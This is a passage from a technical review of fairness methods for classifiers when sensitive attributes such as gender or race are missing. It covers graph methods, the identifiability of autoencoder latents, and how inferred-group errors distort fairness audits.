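| Pokec-n | 11.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

The recorded values clearly helped BFtS, particularly on German and the basketball data. Without them, the imputer learns from the labels y, on the assumption that people with the less common outcome belong to the disadvantaged group, which makes the inferred attribute close to a copy of the label.

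The advantage over FairGNN is smaller, and only part of it comes from assuming the worst case. BFtS also trains its imputer with a loss that gives more weight to the smaller group. With an ordinary loss, its gap was 4.1 points on German, still better than FairGNN's, but 2.1 on the basketball data, worse than FairGNN's. The weighted loss may also help explain why the imputer was at least as accurate as FairGNN's on all six datasets (63% against 56% on Bail, for example), even though it is trained for the worst case. The experiments hid values according to the number of links, not gender or race, so they do not cover the lender's main concern.

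### Two recent graph methods

FairGLite addresses uneven disclosure by guessing the missing values and giving more weight to the more certain guesses. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, train a graph network on the recorded values, freeze it and use it to assign everyone else to a group. A second network then learns a mask that multiplies the entries of each person's representation to bring the two groups closer, as measured by MMD. This network is also trained to predict the label and reconstruct the links. People whose group is more certain get more weight in the MMD. For example, if three people are classified as women with confidence 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, their weights are 0.40, 0.38 and 0.23.

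These weights help when the estimator assigns low confidence to its doubtful guesses. They don't correct the error in the lender's example, where uneven disclosure makes everyone who left the field blank look more likely to be a man than they are. The experiments hid 40% of the values at random, so they did not test uneven disclosure. They also left 60% of the values visible, which is more than twice the share of users who disclose such information voluntarily, according to research that Wang, Yin and colleagues cite.

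*Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends FDVAE's design to graphs. Its method, FGLISA, has two latent vectors, an HGR penalty between them and a decoder for the links. FGLISA first trains the part that infers the attribute, then holds the result constant while it makes the classifier fairer. The main article does not state what share of the sensitive attribute values it kept.

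FGLISA's fairness loss keeps the main classifier's predictions but has a different problem. It compares each group's predictions with those of the whole population, takes the difference between the two distances, and divides by the distance between the groups:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BFL}}=\frac{|D_{0,\text{all}}-D_{1,\text{all}}|}{D_{0,1}}.$$

The distances are supposed to be MMDs. The whole population is a mixture of the two groups, so its distance from each group depends only on the groups' sizes and on $D_{0,1}$. If the groups make up 30% and 70% of people, the squared distances are $0.49\,D_{0,1}$ and $0.09\,D_{0,1}$, and the loss is 0.40 however unequal the predictions are. If the groups are of equal size, the loss is always zero. The printed formula for D differs slightly from an MMD because it compares one person's approval probability with another person's probability of belonging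 to a group, which makes little sense as a measure of fairness. But removing the loss made FGLISA less fair in the experiments, so the code presumably computes something else.

Both papers report the same parity gaps for a plain GCN as *fairGNN-WOD*, which uses no recorded values, so it is natural to compare the three:

| Method | Credit | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 0.117 ± 0.013 | 0.075 ± 0.025 | 0.084 ± 0.013 |
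| fairGNN-WOD, none recorded | 0.036 ± 0.015 | 0.028 ± 0.013 | 0.028 ± 0.013 |
| FairGLite, 60% recorded | 0.035 ± 0.015 | 0.031 ± 0.013 | 0.023 ± 0.018 |
| FGLISA, share not stated | 0.058 ± 0.013 | 0.027 ± 0.010 | 0.016 ± 0.013 |

Recorded values seem to have brought almost no benefit here. FairGLite's gaps are practically the same as fairGNN-WOD's, and FGLISA's is larger on Credit. FairGLite's accuracy was 74.3% on Credit, compared with 75.4% for fairGNN-WOD, so it did not use the extra information to predict better either. (On Pokec the scores are hard to compare, because the plain GCN's 0.699 on Pokec-z is an AUC in the fairGNN-WOD paper and an accuracy in the other two.)

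The baseline results differ between papers, even though the GCN rows are identical. On the credit data, Wang, Yin and colleagues report that FairGNN slightly increased the parity gap, from 11.7 to 12.3 points, while in Lina and Silva's experiments it cut the gap by more than half. Comparing BFtS with and without recorded values is more informative, because the same researchers ran both versions on the same data.

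Pokec may also be a poor dataset for detecting the benefit, because its links already predict region so well. A better test would hide gender for most users and compare the same method with and without the remaining values, but all of these Pokec experiments used region.

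## Whether the latent variable recovers the intended attribute

If a lender has no recorded values of the sensitive attribute, it can only check how well its model fits the records it does have. Models whose latent variables represent quite different things can fit those records equally well.

### Different models with the same fit

A statistical model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data:

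$$p_\theta(x)=p_{\theta'}(x)\ \text{for all } x\quad\Rightarrow\quad\theta=\theta'.$$

With enough data, an identifiable model has only one best setting of its parameters, which fixes the role of each latent variable. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that ordinary VAEs lack this property. Training brings the model's distribution of records close to the real one, but does not guarantee anything about the latent variables used to generate them.

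Swapping the names of two groups is the simplest change that leaves the fit untouched, and it does no harm to a fairness penalty. Rotation is less obvious. Suppose the true causes of a lender's records are g, which reflects gender, and w, which reflects wealth, and that they are independent standard normal variables. Now define

$$u=\frac{g+w}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{g-w}{\sqrt2}.$$

The variables u and v are also independent standard normals. A decoder that receives them can recover $g=(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $w=(u-v)/\sqrt2$ in its first layer and then proceed as before, so every record keeps the same probability. But no single dimension now represents gender, since u and v each have a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value with both g and w.

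Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this extends beyond the normal distribution. For any prior with at least two independent latent dimensions, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as z, but changing any one dimension of z changes every dimension of $f(z)$. (For a uniform prior, one can convert each dimension to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back.) A method that uses only the records can't distinguish z from $f(z)$, so if it separates the causes correctly when they are z, it must mix them when they are $f(z)$.

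*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the proof covers only priors with independent dimensions, but these include the standard normal priors in SRCVAE and FairWS. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) offers a more hopeful caveat, that the theorem ignores the structure of real data, which may lead a model towards the right solution in practice.

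Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known causes, such as an object's shape and position. They used six kinds of VAE, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The kind of VAE explained on average 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the causes, and the kind and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. Neither the ELBO nor the reconstruction error reliably identified the models that separated the causes well. Settings that had worked on another dataset, judged by another measure of separation, did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in only 54.9% of trials.

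A lender trains its autoencoder on one dataset and has no true causes to compare the inferred ones with. It could still train with several seeds and check whether the inferred groups agree. If they disagree, at least some of the runs are wrong. Even if they agree, the runs may all have grouped applicants by town rather than gender.

The theorem is less of a problem for a fairness penalty that covers the whole latent vector. Since f is one-to-one, $f(z)$ contains the same information as z, so a prediction has the same HGR correlation with either vector. SRCVAE penalises dependence on the whole vector, so it doesn't need gender to have a dimension of its own. The mixing matters when a method splits the latent variables in two and penalises only one part, as FairWS does.

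### Restoring identifiability

Khemakhem and colleagues also proved a positive result. It requires an extra observed variable u, such as a time period or a class label, that changes the distribution of the latent variables. For each value of u, the latent variables must still be independent of each other.

For example, suppose u is the branch where a customer applied. At the first branch, g and w both have variance 1, and the rotated pair fits equally well. At the second branch, g has variance 4 and w has variance 1. The rotated variables then each have variance 2.5, and their covariance is $(4-1)/2=1.5$, so they are no longer independent. A model that requires independence within each branch therefore rules out the rotation.

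The theorem requires u to take at least $nk+1$ values, where n is the number of latent variables and k is the number of adjustable parameters in each one's distribution. These values must shift the parameters in sufficiently different ways. Two normal variables whose means and variances both change require at least five branches, and five such variables require at least eleven. If only the means change, the rotation problem remains. The decoder must also be one-to-one, apart from noise.

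When all this holds, the model recovers the true latent variables up to reordering and some rescaling. Gender would have its own dimension, but the lender would still need some recorded values, or considerable insight, to know which one. In a test on artificial data with five latent variables and 40 values of u, the recovered variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, and three VAEs without u did much worse.

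A lender's records consist largely of categories, such as occupation and marital status. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their theorem covered such discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. They still suspect that the claim is true, because their experiments on discrete data worked.

Later work removed the need for u by restricting the model in other ways. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, assume that the latent variables follow a mixture of normal distributions and that the decoder is piecewise affine, which is true of networks with the common ReLU activation. Their weakest result determines the distribution of the latent variables up to an affine transformation, meaning a shift and any invertible linear map. Under stronger assumptions, they also recover the decoder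 and the hidden group behind each part of the mixture.

This suits a binary attribute rather well. If women and men form two clusters in the latent space, an affine transformation can move, stretch or rotate the clusters, but each person stays in the same one. A single normal distribution has no such clusters, and the remaining freedom includes the rotation that caused the original problem. SRCVAE and FairWS both use a single normal distribution, so a mixture prior would be a natural change to try. It would not identify what the clusters represent, however, and they could correspond to two towns instead of women and men.

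### A good ELBO with a wrong answer

*fairGNN-WOD* justifies its inference by citing the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE) of Louizos et al. (2017). CEVAE estimates the effect of a treatment when a hidden cause influences both treatment and outcome, and researchers have only noisy proxies for that cause. Louizos et al. proved that the estimate is correct if the model recovers the joint distribution of the hidden and observed variables.

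Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, object that a VAE can't strictly satisfy this condition because it is not identifiable. They therefore tested a weaker condition, whether CEVAE estimates the treatment effect correctly even if its latent variable doesn't match the hidden cause, starting with artificial data for which exact methods exist.

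A linear CEVAE with one latent dimension was provably correct when all variables were normal, all relationships were linear, data were unlimited and training was perfect. With a second, unnecessary dimension, some starting values led to a wrong effect and an ELBO indistinguishable from that of the correct model. This was rare with random starting values, because posterior collapse usually left the extra dimension unused. When Rissanen and Marttinen prevented collapse in a linear model with ten dimensions, its estimates became systematically wrong. SRCVAE drops the KL term and FairWS gives it a weight of about 0.01 for the sensitive vector, so both lose most of the accidental protection that collapse provides.

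CEVAE also had trouble when the hidden cause was binary and the latent variable normal. Its estimates were reasonable but did not converge to the right answer as the data grew. A version with a binary latent variable could converge to it, though on some datasets it tended to get stuck in poor solutions. SRCVAE and FairWS use normal variables to represent a binary gender, while fairGNN-WOD uses a binary one.

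The problem most relevant to the Adult data arises when proxies repeat each other. Rissanen and Marttinen added copies of the two proxies, which doubled the reward for reconstructing them. The ELBO could then grow without limit while the latent variables came to copy the proxies. Halving the weight on the proxies fixed this in the simplest data. In more realistic data, based on a study of premature infants, no weight worked consistently, and choosing one requires knowing the right answer.

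In the Adult dataset, the columns for marital status and position in the household both record whether someone is married. Suppose half of the people are married, women make up half of both the married and the unmarried, and the household column has only the values "husband", "wife" and "single". Storing marriage in the latent variable reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.69 nats for each column, or 1.39 in total. Storing gender reduces the total by only 0.35, because gender only helps distinguish husbands from wives. A latent variable with room for one yes-or-no fact would therefore encode marriage.

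The latent variables in SRCVAE and FairWS can store both facts because they have more than one dimension. Extra dimensions can also help in some cases. When Rissanen and Marttinen added a very noisy third proxy, a single latent dimension modelled the noise, and a second was necessary to estimate the effect correctly. A fairness penalty can also work with a latent vector that would ruin an estimate of a treatment effect. For example, a vector that simply copied the household column would still reveal the gender of every husband and wife.

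### What the three methods assume

SRCVAE's additional observed variables, $x_c$, are the features that gender doesn't cause, and they can't serve as u. Khemakhem and colleagues need the latent variables to vary with u, whereas SRCVAE penalises any dependence between z and $x_c$. SRCVAE's causal graph rules out only some of the things z could represent, so Grari and colleagues rely on z being large enough to hold gender alongside the rest. This requirement is weaker than identifiability, but a good fit doesn't establish it either.

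FairWS could mix the sensitive attribute with other information across its two latent vectors, a and z. Let g again reflect gender, let w now reflect age, and suppose both influence only the relevant features $x^r$. The intended solution stores g in a. With $\beta=1$, the model fits just as well if a stores $(g+w)/\sqrt2$ and z stores $(g-w)/\sqrt2$, because the decoder for $x^r$ receives both a and z. A classifier whose score equals $(g-w)/\sqrt2$ then has zero covariance with a but a correlation of 0.71 with g. The penalty on mutual information doesn't prevent this, because the two mixtures are independent.

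With β at 0.01, however, the penalty for storing information in a is so small that the best solution stores both g and w there. The weight β therefore does more than the model's structure to keep gender out of z.

The single yes-or-no variable S in fairGNN-WOD leaves less room for mixing, but nothing makes its two values correspond to a particular attribute. *fairGNN-WOD* argues that accurately recovering the joint distribution of S, the latent vector, the links and the features would also recover the missing attribute. A company can't check whether it has recovered that distribution, because its data contain only the links and features.

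None of the three methods meets the conditions of a theorem that would guarantee that its latent variable represents gender. The methods may still recover gender in practice, and researchers can test this on datasets that record gender.

### Measured recovery in FairWS and SRCVAE

Zhu and colleagues ran the same clustering test on all three datasets as on Animate, using a mixture of two normal distributions to form the clusters. The table gives the AUC for FairWS, SRCVAE and the raw relevant features:

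| Method | Adult (gender) | Credit Defaulter (age) | Animate (rating habit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of raw features | 0.509 ± 0.012 | 0.524 ± 0.005 | 0.536 ± 0.009 |
| SRCVAE | 0.702 ± 0.028 | 0.674 ± 0.019 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| FairWS, no mutual-information penalty | 0.748 ± 0.010 | 0.705 ± 0.036 | 0.780 ± 0.003 |
| FairWS with the penalty | 0.770 ± 0.046 | 0.699 ± 0.004 | 0.793 ± 0.001 |

For example, if 70% of women and 80% of men are in the right cluster, the AUC is 0.75. Putting everybody in one cluster gives 0.5, even if the groups differ in size.

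The clusters are unlabelled, and swapping their labels turns a score of 0.75 into 0.25. Matching them to the real groups requires the true attribute values. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they matched them, but a lender with no recorded values couldn't do it. The paper also uses true attributes to show which values of β work well.

The scores were computed on the training data. This matters less than it would for an ordinary classifier, because the autoencoder never saw the true attribute and so couldn't memorise it, and because FairWS uses the inferred attribute only for people in the training data. But the encoder had everyone's true label y, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it would infer the gender of a new applicant.

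FairWS did better than SRCVAE on all three datasets, although the difference on Credit Defaulter was within the variation between runs. The mutual-information penalty had a clear effect only on Animate, and that effect was small.

On Adult, a rule that labels every husband a man and everyone else a woman would probably beat both methods. It puts practically all women in the right group, so its AUC is one half plus half the share of men who are husbands. That exceeds FairWS's 0.748 if at least half of the men are husbands. In the original Adult data the share is about 60%, which gives an AUC of about 0.80. The rule depends on a person knowing that husbands are men. Neither an autoencoder nor a clustering algorithm has that knowledge, which explains how clusters of the raw features could score 0.51 even though those features include the column that identifies husbands.

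The choice of relevant features visibly affected recovery. In a separate test on Adult, the expert's three features gave an AUC of 0.762, replacing one of them with an irrelevant feature gave 0.702, and choosing all three at random gave 0.668. The parity gap hardly changed across these choices.

Clusters are also an imperfect measure of whether the latent space is useful for the fairness penalty. They show whether gender is the main division in that space, but the penalty can work if gender is encoded in any form to which it is sensitive. For example, the latent vectors might form two large clusters for high and low income and still encode gender perfectly in another dimension, in which case the penalty would be effective despite a poor cluster score.

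A better test would train a classifier to predict true gender from the latent vector and score it on people outside its training data. For FairWS the classifier should be linear, because a covariance penalty acts only on weighted sums of the vector's entries. For SRCVAE it could be a neural network, because HGR allows any function of the vector. Neither paper reports such a test. The only recovery score for SRCVAE on Adult, 0.702, comes from a competing paper's experiment and may understate how much information about gender the vector contains.

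### FDVAE and the constant guess

FDVAE has a decoder that predicts the attribute directly, so no one has to label its clusters. Wang, Wu and colleagues report how often it correctly recovered a missing gender at two levels of masking. They hid the gender of 20% of the favoured group and 10% of the other group at the lighter level, and 40% and 20% at the heavier level.

| Dataset | Lighter masking | Heavier masking | Lighter masking, no separation penalty |
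|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 67.5% | 65.9% | 62.6% |
| COMPAS | 70.1% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| CelebA | 64.0% | 61.6% | 60.0% |

The last column shows results for a variant without the HGR penalty that separates gender from other information. The penalty added four to seven points, which supports using two latent vectors.

Whether 67.5% is a good result depends on how accurate it would be to guess the same gender every time. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe the scores as accuracy in recovering missing values, so this baseline should be calculated for the people whose gender they hid, among whom the favoured group is over-represented. For example, if half of 10,000 people are in the favoured group, the lighter masking hides the gender of 1,000 favoured people and 500 others. Always guessing the favoured group would be right for 1,000 of these 1,500 people, or 66.7%.

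In general, if the favoured group makes up a share f of everyone, its share among people with a hidden gender is

$$\frac{0.2f}{0.2f+0.1(1-f)}=\frac{2f}{1+f}.$$

The heavier masking gives the same result because it doubles both rates. Wang, Wu and colleagues do not report the gender shares or which gender they treat as favoured, but the formula gives the favoured group's share above which the constant guess beats FDVAE. At the lighter masking level, this threshold is 50.9% on Adult, 54.0% on COMPAS and 47.1% on CelebA.

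Men are the usual example of a favoured group in this literature, and they outnumber women by about two to one in the original Adult data. If the version used here is similar, always guessing "man" would be right for about 80% of the hidden values, well above FDVAE's 67.5%.

This comparison is slightly unfair to FDVAE because the constant guess is accurate only if one picks the right group, and the recorded values can suggest the wrong one. With two equal groups, the lighter masking leaves 4,000 favoured people and 4,500 others on record, so guessing the larger recorded group would be right for only a third of the hidden values. However, this reversal happens only when the groups are nearly equal. With two men for every woman, men are also the majority on record.

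FDVAE may still have learned something even though it scored below the constant guess. A model that is right for 67.5% of men and 67.5% of women has an AUC of 0.675, while the constant guess has an AUC of 0.5. That model would be more useful for a fairness penalty, which needs to tell the groups apart. But a model that called nearly everybody a man could also have an overall accuracy of 67.5% if two thirds of the group were men. Reporting the accuracy separately for women and men would have distinguished the two cases.

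fairGNN-WOD would be the easiest of these methods to score, because its inferred attribute is a single yes-or-no value, but the paper reports no recovery figure. The researchers had hidden the true regions of Pokec users only for training and validation. They could have compared the inferred groups with region, and also with gender and age, which the profiles record. That would have shown directly whether the model had found the attribute they were after or another one.

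## Measuring unfairness with inferred groups

A lender that has trained its classifier will want to check whether women and men now get loans equally often. If it has no record of anyone's gender, it can only compare the people its model infers to be women with those it infers to be men. The gap between these inferred groups can be smaller or larger than the real gap, and it can be zero even when the real gap is wide. How much the two gaps differ depends on how the inference errors relate to the lender's decisions.

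### How errors shrink a gap

Let $\hat S$ be a yes-or-no guess at a person's gender, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the approval rates of men ($S=1$) and women ($S=0$). Suppose that among people of the same gender, the guess is unrelated to whether they get a loan. The inferred men are then a mixture of real men, whom the lender approves at rate $r_1$, and women, whom it approves at rate $r_0$:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid\hat S=1)=P(S=1\mid\hat S=1)\,r_1+P(S=0\mid\hat S=1)\,r_0.$$

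The same equation holds for the inferred women, with $\hat S=0$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{measured gap}=(r_1-r_0)\big[P(S=1\mid\hat S=1)-P(S=1\mid\hat S=0)\big].$$

If 70% of the inferred men and 20% of the inferred women are really men, the factor in brackets is 0.5, and a true gap of 0.10 appears as 0.05. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) prove a matching bound under the same assumption. The measurement is wrong by at most the true gap times the sum of the proportions misclassified in each inferred group, here 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

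The factor also depends on group size. A proxy that is right for 80% of each group has a factor of 0.6 if the groups are equal in size. If one group makes up only 10% of applicants, just 31% of the people assigned to it belong to it, and the factor falls to 0.28. The same proxy then understates discrimination against the smaller group much more than it would if the groups were equal in size.

A lender that knew the two shares could recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by the factor. It would need some recorded values to estimate the shares, and the assumption behind the formula would have to hold. The assumption is doubtful when the classifier and the autoencoder use the same features. For example, an unusual occupation can both help a woman get a loan and lead the autoencoder to classify her as a man.

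### How errors hide a gap

Once the errors are related to the decisions, equal approval rates for the inferred groups no longer imply equal rates for the real ones. In this invented case there are 100 men and 100 women, and the proxy is right for 80% of each:

| | Inferred men | Inferred women |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 40 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Women approved | 2 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| All approved | 42 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

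The measured gap in approval rates between inferred men and inferred women is zero, but the lender approves 58% of actual men and 26% of actual women. It approves nearly all of the men whom the proxy misclassifies as women, which raises the rate for inferred women, and it rejects nearly all of the women whom the proxy misclassifies as men.

Fairness training can produce this pattern because it penalises only the gap between the inferred groups, and the classifier's features may predict where the inferred attribute is wrong. A lender that audits its classifier with the same inferred attribute it used in training will therefore see the measured gap close even if the gap between the real groups remains. Grari and colleagues' theorem bounding unfairness rules this out only if the latent vector fully encodes gender.

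Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose that 30% of men and 10% of women would repay a loan, and that the inferred attribute is a copy of the repayment label, as it could be in SRCVAE or FairWS. A classifier that predicts repayment perfectly approves everyone in one inferred group and nobody in the other. The measured gap in approval rates is then 100 percentage points, while the real gap between men and women is 20.

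### Definite guesses and probabilities

An auditor who has each person's probability of belonging to a group can use it to assign them to one group or use the probability directly. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out how each choice distorts the measured gap between groups. Their thresholded estimate assigns people to a group if their probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5 or 0.8, and leaves out anyone who doesn't exceed it for either group. Their weighted estimate counts everyone partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities. FDVAE's estimated group disparity uses the same weighting.

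The paper's examples infer people's race from their neighbourhood. A rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. With a cut-off of 0.5, everyone in the rich neighbourhood counts as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged. The first two rows of the table are from the paper, and the third reverses the second. Each approval column lists the advantaged group first, and the gaps are in percentage points.

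| Approved, rich area | Approved, poor area | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 80% / 70% | 30% / 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |

The thresholded estimate is too large in all three cases because it compares rich and poor neighbourhoods instead of the two groups. In the first row, the attenuation formula predicts a measured gap of 16 points. The formula fails because neighbourhood affects the decision directly, even among people of the same group.

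The weighted estimate has only one source of error, which is unequal treatment of people with the same proxy value Z (here, people in the same neighbourhood). In large samples, its error in a group's approval rate is

$$-\frac{E\big[\text{Cov}(\mathbb{1}[S=u],\hat Y\mid Z)\big]}{P(S=u)},$$

where $\mathbb{1}[S=u]$ is 1 for members of group u and 0 for everyone else. In the third row, the covariance for the advantaged group is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021 in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by one half gives 0.042, so the estimate is 4.2 points too low for the advantaged group and 4.2 too high for the other, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21.6.

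Chen and colleagues then tested both estimates on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include self-reported race. They used the racial composition of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. The thresholded estimate overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the error grew with the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. The weighted estimate understated the gaps because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

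The true gaps in the mortgage data therefore lay between the two estimates. An auditor cannot assume the same for other data, because both estimates in the second row of the table are too large.

When a lender audits its own classifier, the weighted estimate of the demographic parity gap is exact if Z includes every feature the classifier uses and the lender has the correct probability that a person with those features is a man. Including every feature means that people with the same Z always get the same score, so the covariance is zero. If an autoencoder is trained without recorded gender, nothing in its training makes its latent values match these probabilities.

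### A race proxy in insurance data

Both kinds of distortion appear in a recent test on insurance prices. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, with the average car insurance premium for their age, gender and ZIP code. They then inferred each voter's race as the most probable group under BIFSG, which combines the probabilities suggested by first name, surname and location.

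When voters were grouped by self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. Of the people the proxy labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, compared with 10.7% of those it labelled white. The difference between these shares gives an attenuation factor of 0.63, which would shrink the gap to $1.68. Xin and colleagues calculated the effect of misclassification across all five groups in their data and got $1.71. But the actual gap in premiums between the inferred groups was $3.42, twice what misclassification alone would produce and 29% larger than the gap by self-reported race.

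Location explains much of the difference. The proxy is more likely to label white people Black if they live in a mostly Black area, and those people pay that area's premiums. Even after adjusting for age, gender, and local income, poverty and unemployment, the proxy overstated the gap by about 30%, at $2.27 instead of the $1.74 found with self-reported race. For Hispanic voters, the same proxy slightly understated the unadjusted gap, at $3.32 instead of $3.55.

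These data probably exaggerate the role of location, because everyone of the same age and gender in a ZIP code has the same premium. Real premiums also depend on driving records and credit history.

Xin and colleagues describe one possible correction, a 2025 method by McCartan and colleagues called BIRDiE. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and location with the same other recorded characteristics. If this holds, the method can use differences in outcome between surnames to estimate differences between races. A lender could hardly use an applicant's occupation or messages in place of surname, because they affect the loan decision directly.

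### Which gaps the data allow

An auditor can calculate every gap consistent with the data instead of choosing an assumption that yields a single number. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor with two datasets. One has decisions and proxies, the other has proxies and true groups, and no identifier links people across the two.

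For each proxy value, the auditor knows what share of people belong to each group and what share got a loan, but not how the two overlap. The overlap must satisfy

$$\max\{P(S{=}1\mid z)+P(\hat Y{=}1\mid z)-1,\,0\}\le P(S{=}1,\hat Y{=}1\mid z)\le\min\{P(S{=}1\mid z),\,P(\hat Y{=}1\mid z)\}.$$

In the second row of the neighbourhood table, the rich area has 70 advantaged residents and 73 approvals among 100 people, so between 43 and 70 of the approvals must have gone to the advantaged group. In the poor area, with 30 advantaged residents and 27 approvals, between 0 and 27 did. Between 43 and 97 of the 100 advantaged people therefore got loans, and since there were 100 approvals in total, between 3 and 57 of the 100 disadvantaged people did. The true gap was 10 points, but these totals allow anything from 94 points in favour of the advantaged group to 14 points against it.

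More data of the same kind would not narrow this range. Kallus and colleagues prove that the parity gap is uncertain whenever some proxy values leave both the group and the decision in doubt. In the first row of the table, neighbourhood fully determines the decision, so the range shrinks to the true gap of 40 points.

On a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, with county and income as proxies, the ranges were wide. They contained the true gaps, but none ruled out a gap of zero. The method was more informative when Kallus and colleagues applied it to an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, using data from 4,891 patients. The proxies were genetic variants closely related to both race and dose. The results showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recommended one less often for Asian patients than for other patients. The comparison between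 white and Black patients remained unclear.

Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, derive a bound that requires only the proxy's error rate and the classifier's mean squared error. It limits a different kind of unfairness, in which scores are too high or too low on average for some group. Let g be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, $\hat g$ the proxy for g, and f the score. Then

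$$\big|E[g(f-Y)]\big|\le\big|E[\hat g(f-Y)]\big|+\min\Big\{\text{err}(\hat g),\sqrt{\text{MSE}(f)\,\text{err}(\hat g)}\Big\}.$$

Suppose women make up half of the applicants, the mean squared error is 0.1, and the first term on the right is 0.01. A proxy that is wrong for 2% of people limits the left side to 0.03, so women's scores are off by at most 0.06 on average. If the proxy is wrong for 20%, that limit rises to 0.30, which is too loose to be useful. At the same 20% error rate, the bound rules out nothing for a group that makes up 10% of applicants, because the left side can never exceed 0.10.

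A lender with no recorded values can't use either method, because its autoencoder doesn't provide the second dataset that Kallus and colleagues need or the error rate that Bharti and colleagues need.

### How accurate the inference has to be

An inferred attribute may help reduce a gap between groups even if it measures that gap poorly. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) is the clearest test of how accurate the inference must be. It compares six existing fairness methods. Three alter the training data, two change how the classifier learns, and one sets a separate decision threshold for each group after training. All six used the inferred attribute, and the study evaluated the results with the true one.

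The study simulated inferring the race of 7,214 criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset and the gender of 30,000 credit card customers, at eleven levels of accuracy from 0% to 100%. At each level, the errors were either equally common in both groups or more common in one. For most methods, the p-rule rose steadily with the accuracy of the inferred attribute, while the classifier's own accuracy hardly changed. The methods performed similarly when the inference was 70% to 80% accurate. Above 90%, separate thresholds gave the best p-rule.

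The third dataset, which covers 736 politicians, had real inference errors. The classifier predicts each politician's party from their tweets. Three neural networks inferred gender, and all were much more accurate for men. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for men and for women) of 76.5%. The p-rule was 0.52 without any fairness method, and the best results were 0.733 with inferred gender and 0.939 with true gender. Using inferred gender therefore achieved about half the improvement of using true gender, and left the classifier below the usual threshold of 0.8. These figures come from a test set of fewer than 150 people, a fifth of the dataset.

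The study recommends using an inferred binary attribute only if it is at least 75% accurate. That may be a sensible minimum, but it doesn't guarantee a reliable measurement. In the example with a hidden 32-point gap, the proxy was 80% accurate. The study's simulations flipped values at random within each group, so the errors were unrelated to anyone's features. Such errors shrink a gap without reversing or hiding it, which probably explains why the three error patterns gave such similar results.

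By this standard, the autoencoders are borderline. For a yes-or-no guess, balanced accuracy equals the AUC, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.77 when FairWS and SRCVAE inferred gender or age. A lender without recorded values wouldn't know whether its guesses met the threshold.

### The case for weak proxies

Zhu, Yao and colleagues argue that an auditor can accurately measure a gap between groups with inaccurate proxies, as long as it has three of them. They see the inaccuracy as an advantage because it exposes less about each person. For example, if a guess of gender is wrong 40% of the time for everyone, seeing it changes the odds that someone is a man by a factor of at most 1.5.

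The method estimates the proxies' error rates from how often they agree. Three numbers are unknown: the share of men, the probability that a proxy labels a man "man", and the probability that it labels a woman "man". The rates at which one given proxy, two given proxies and all three label a person "man" provide three equations. Suppose half of the people are men and each proxy is right 70% of the time. One given proxy then labels 50% of people "man", two given proxies both do so for 29%, and all three do so for 18.5%. Random guesses would give 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Solving the equations recovers the 70%, which the auditor can use to correct the measured gap.

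The auditor can also solve the equations separately for approved and rejected applicants, so that the correction works even if the proxies' errors are related to the decisions. With three suitable proxies, this would reveal the 32-point gap hidden in the earlier example.

Two conditions have to hold. Each proxy must be better than chance, and among people of the same true group (and with the same decision, if error rates are estimated separately by decision), the three must make their errors independently and at the same rates. The second condition is much harder to meet. In the COMPAS test, all three proxies, which had an average accuracy of 69%, inferred race from names, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. For seven classifiers with a true parity gap of about 0.2, the uncorrected measurement was off by 41% to 51% of the gap. Using one set of error rates for everyone reduced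 this to between 11% and 31%. Estimating the rates separately by decision gave errors of 15% to 45%, slightly worse than no correction for two of the classifiers.

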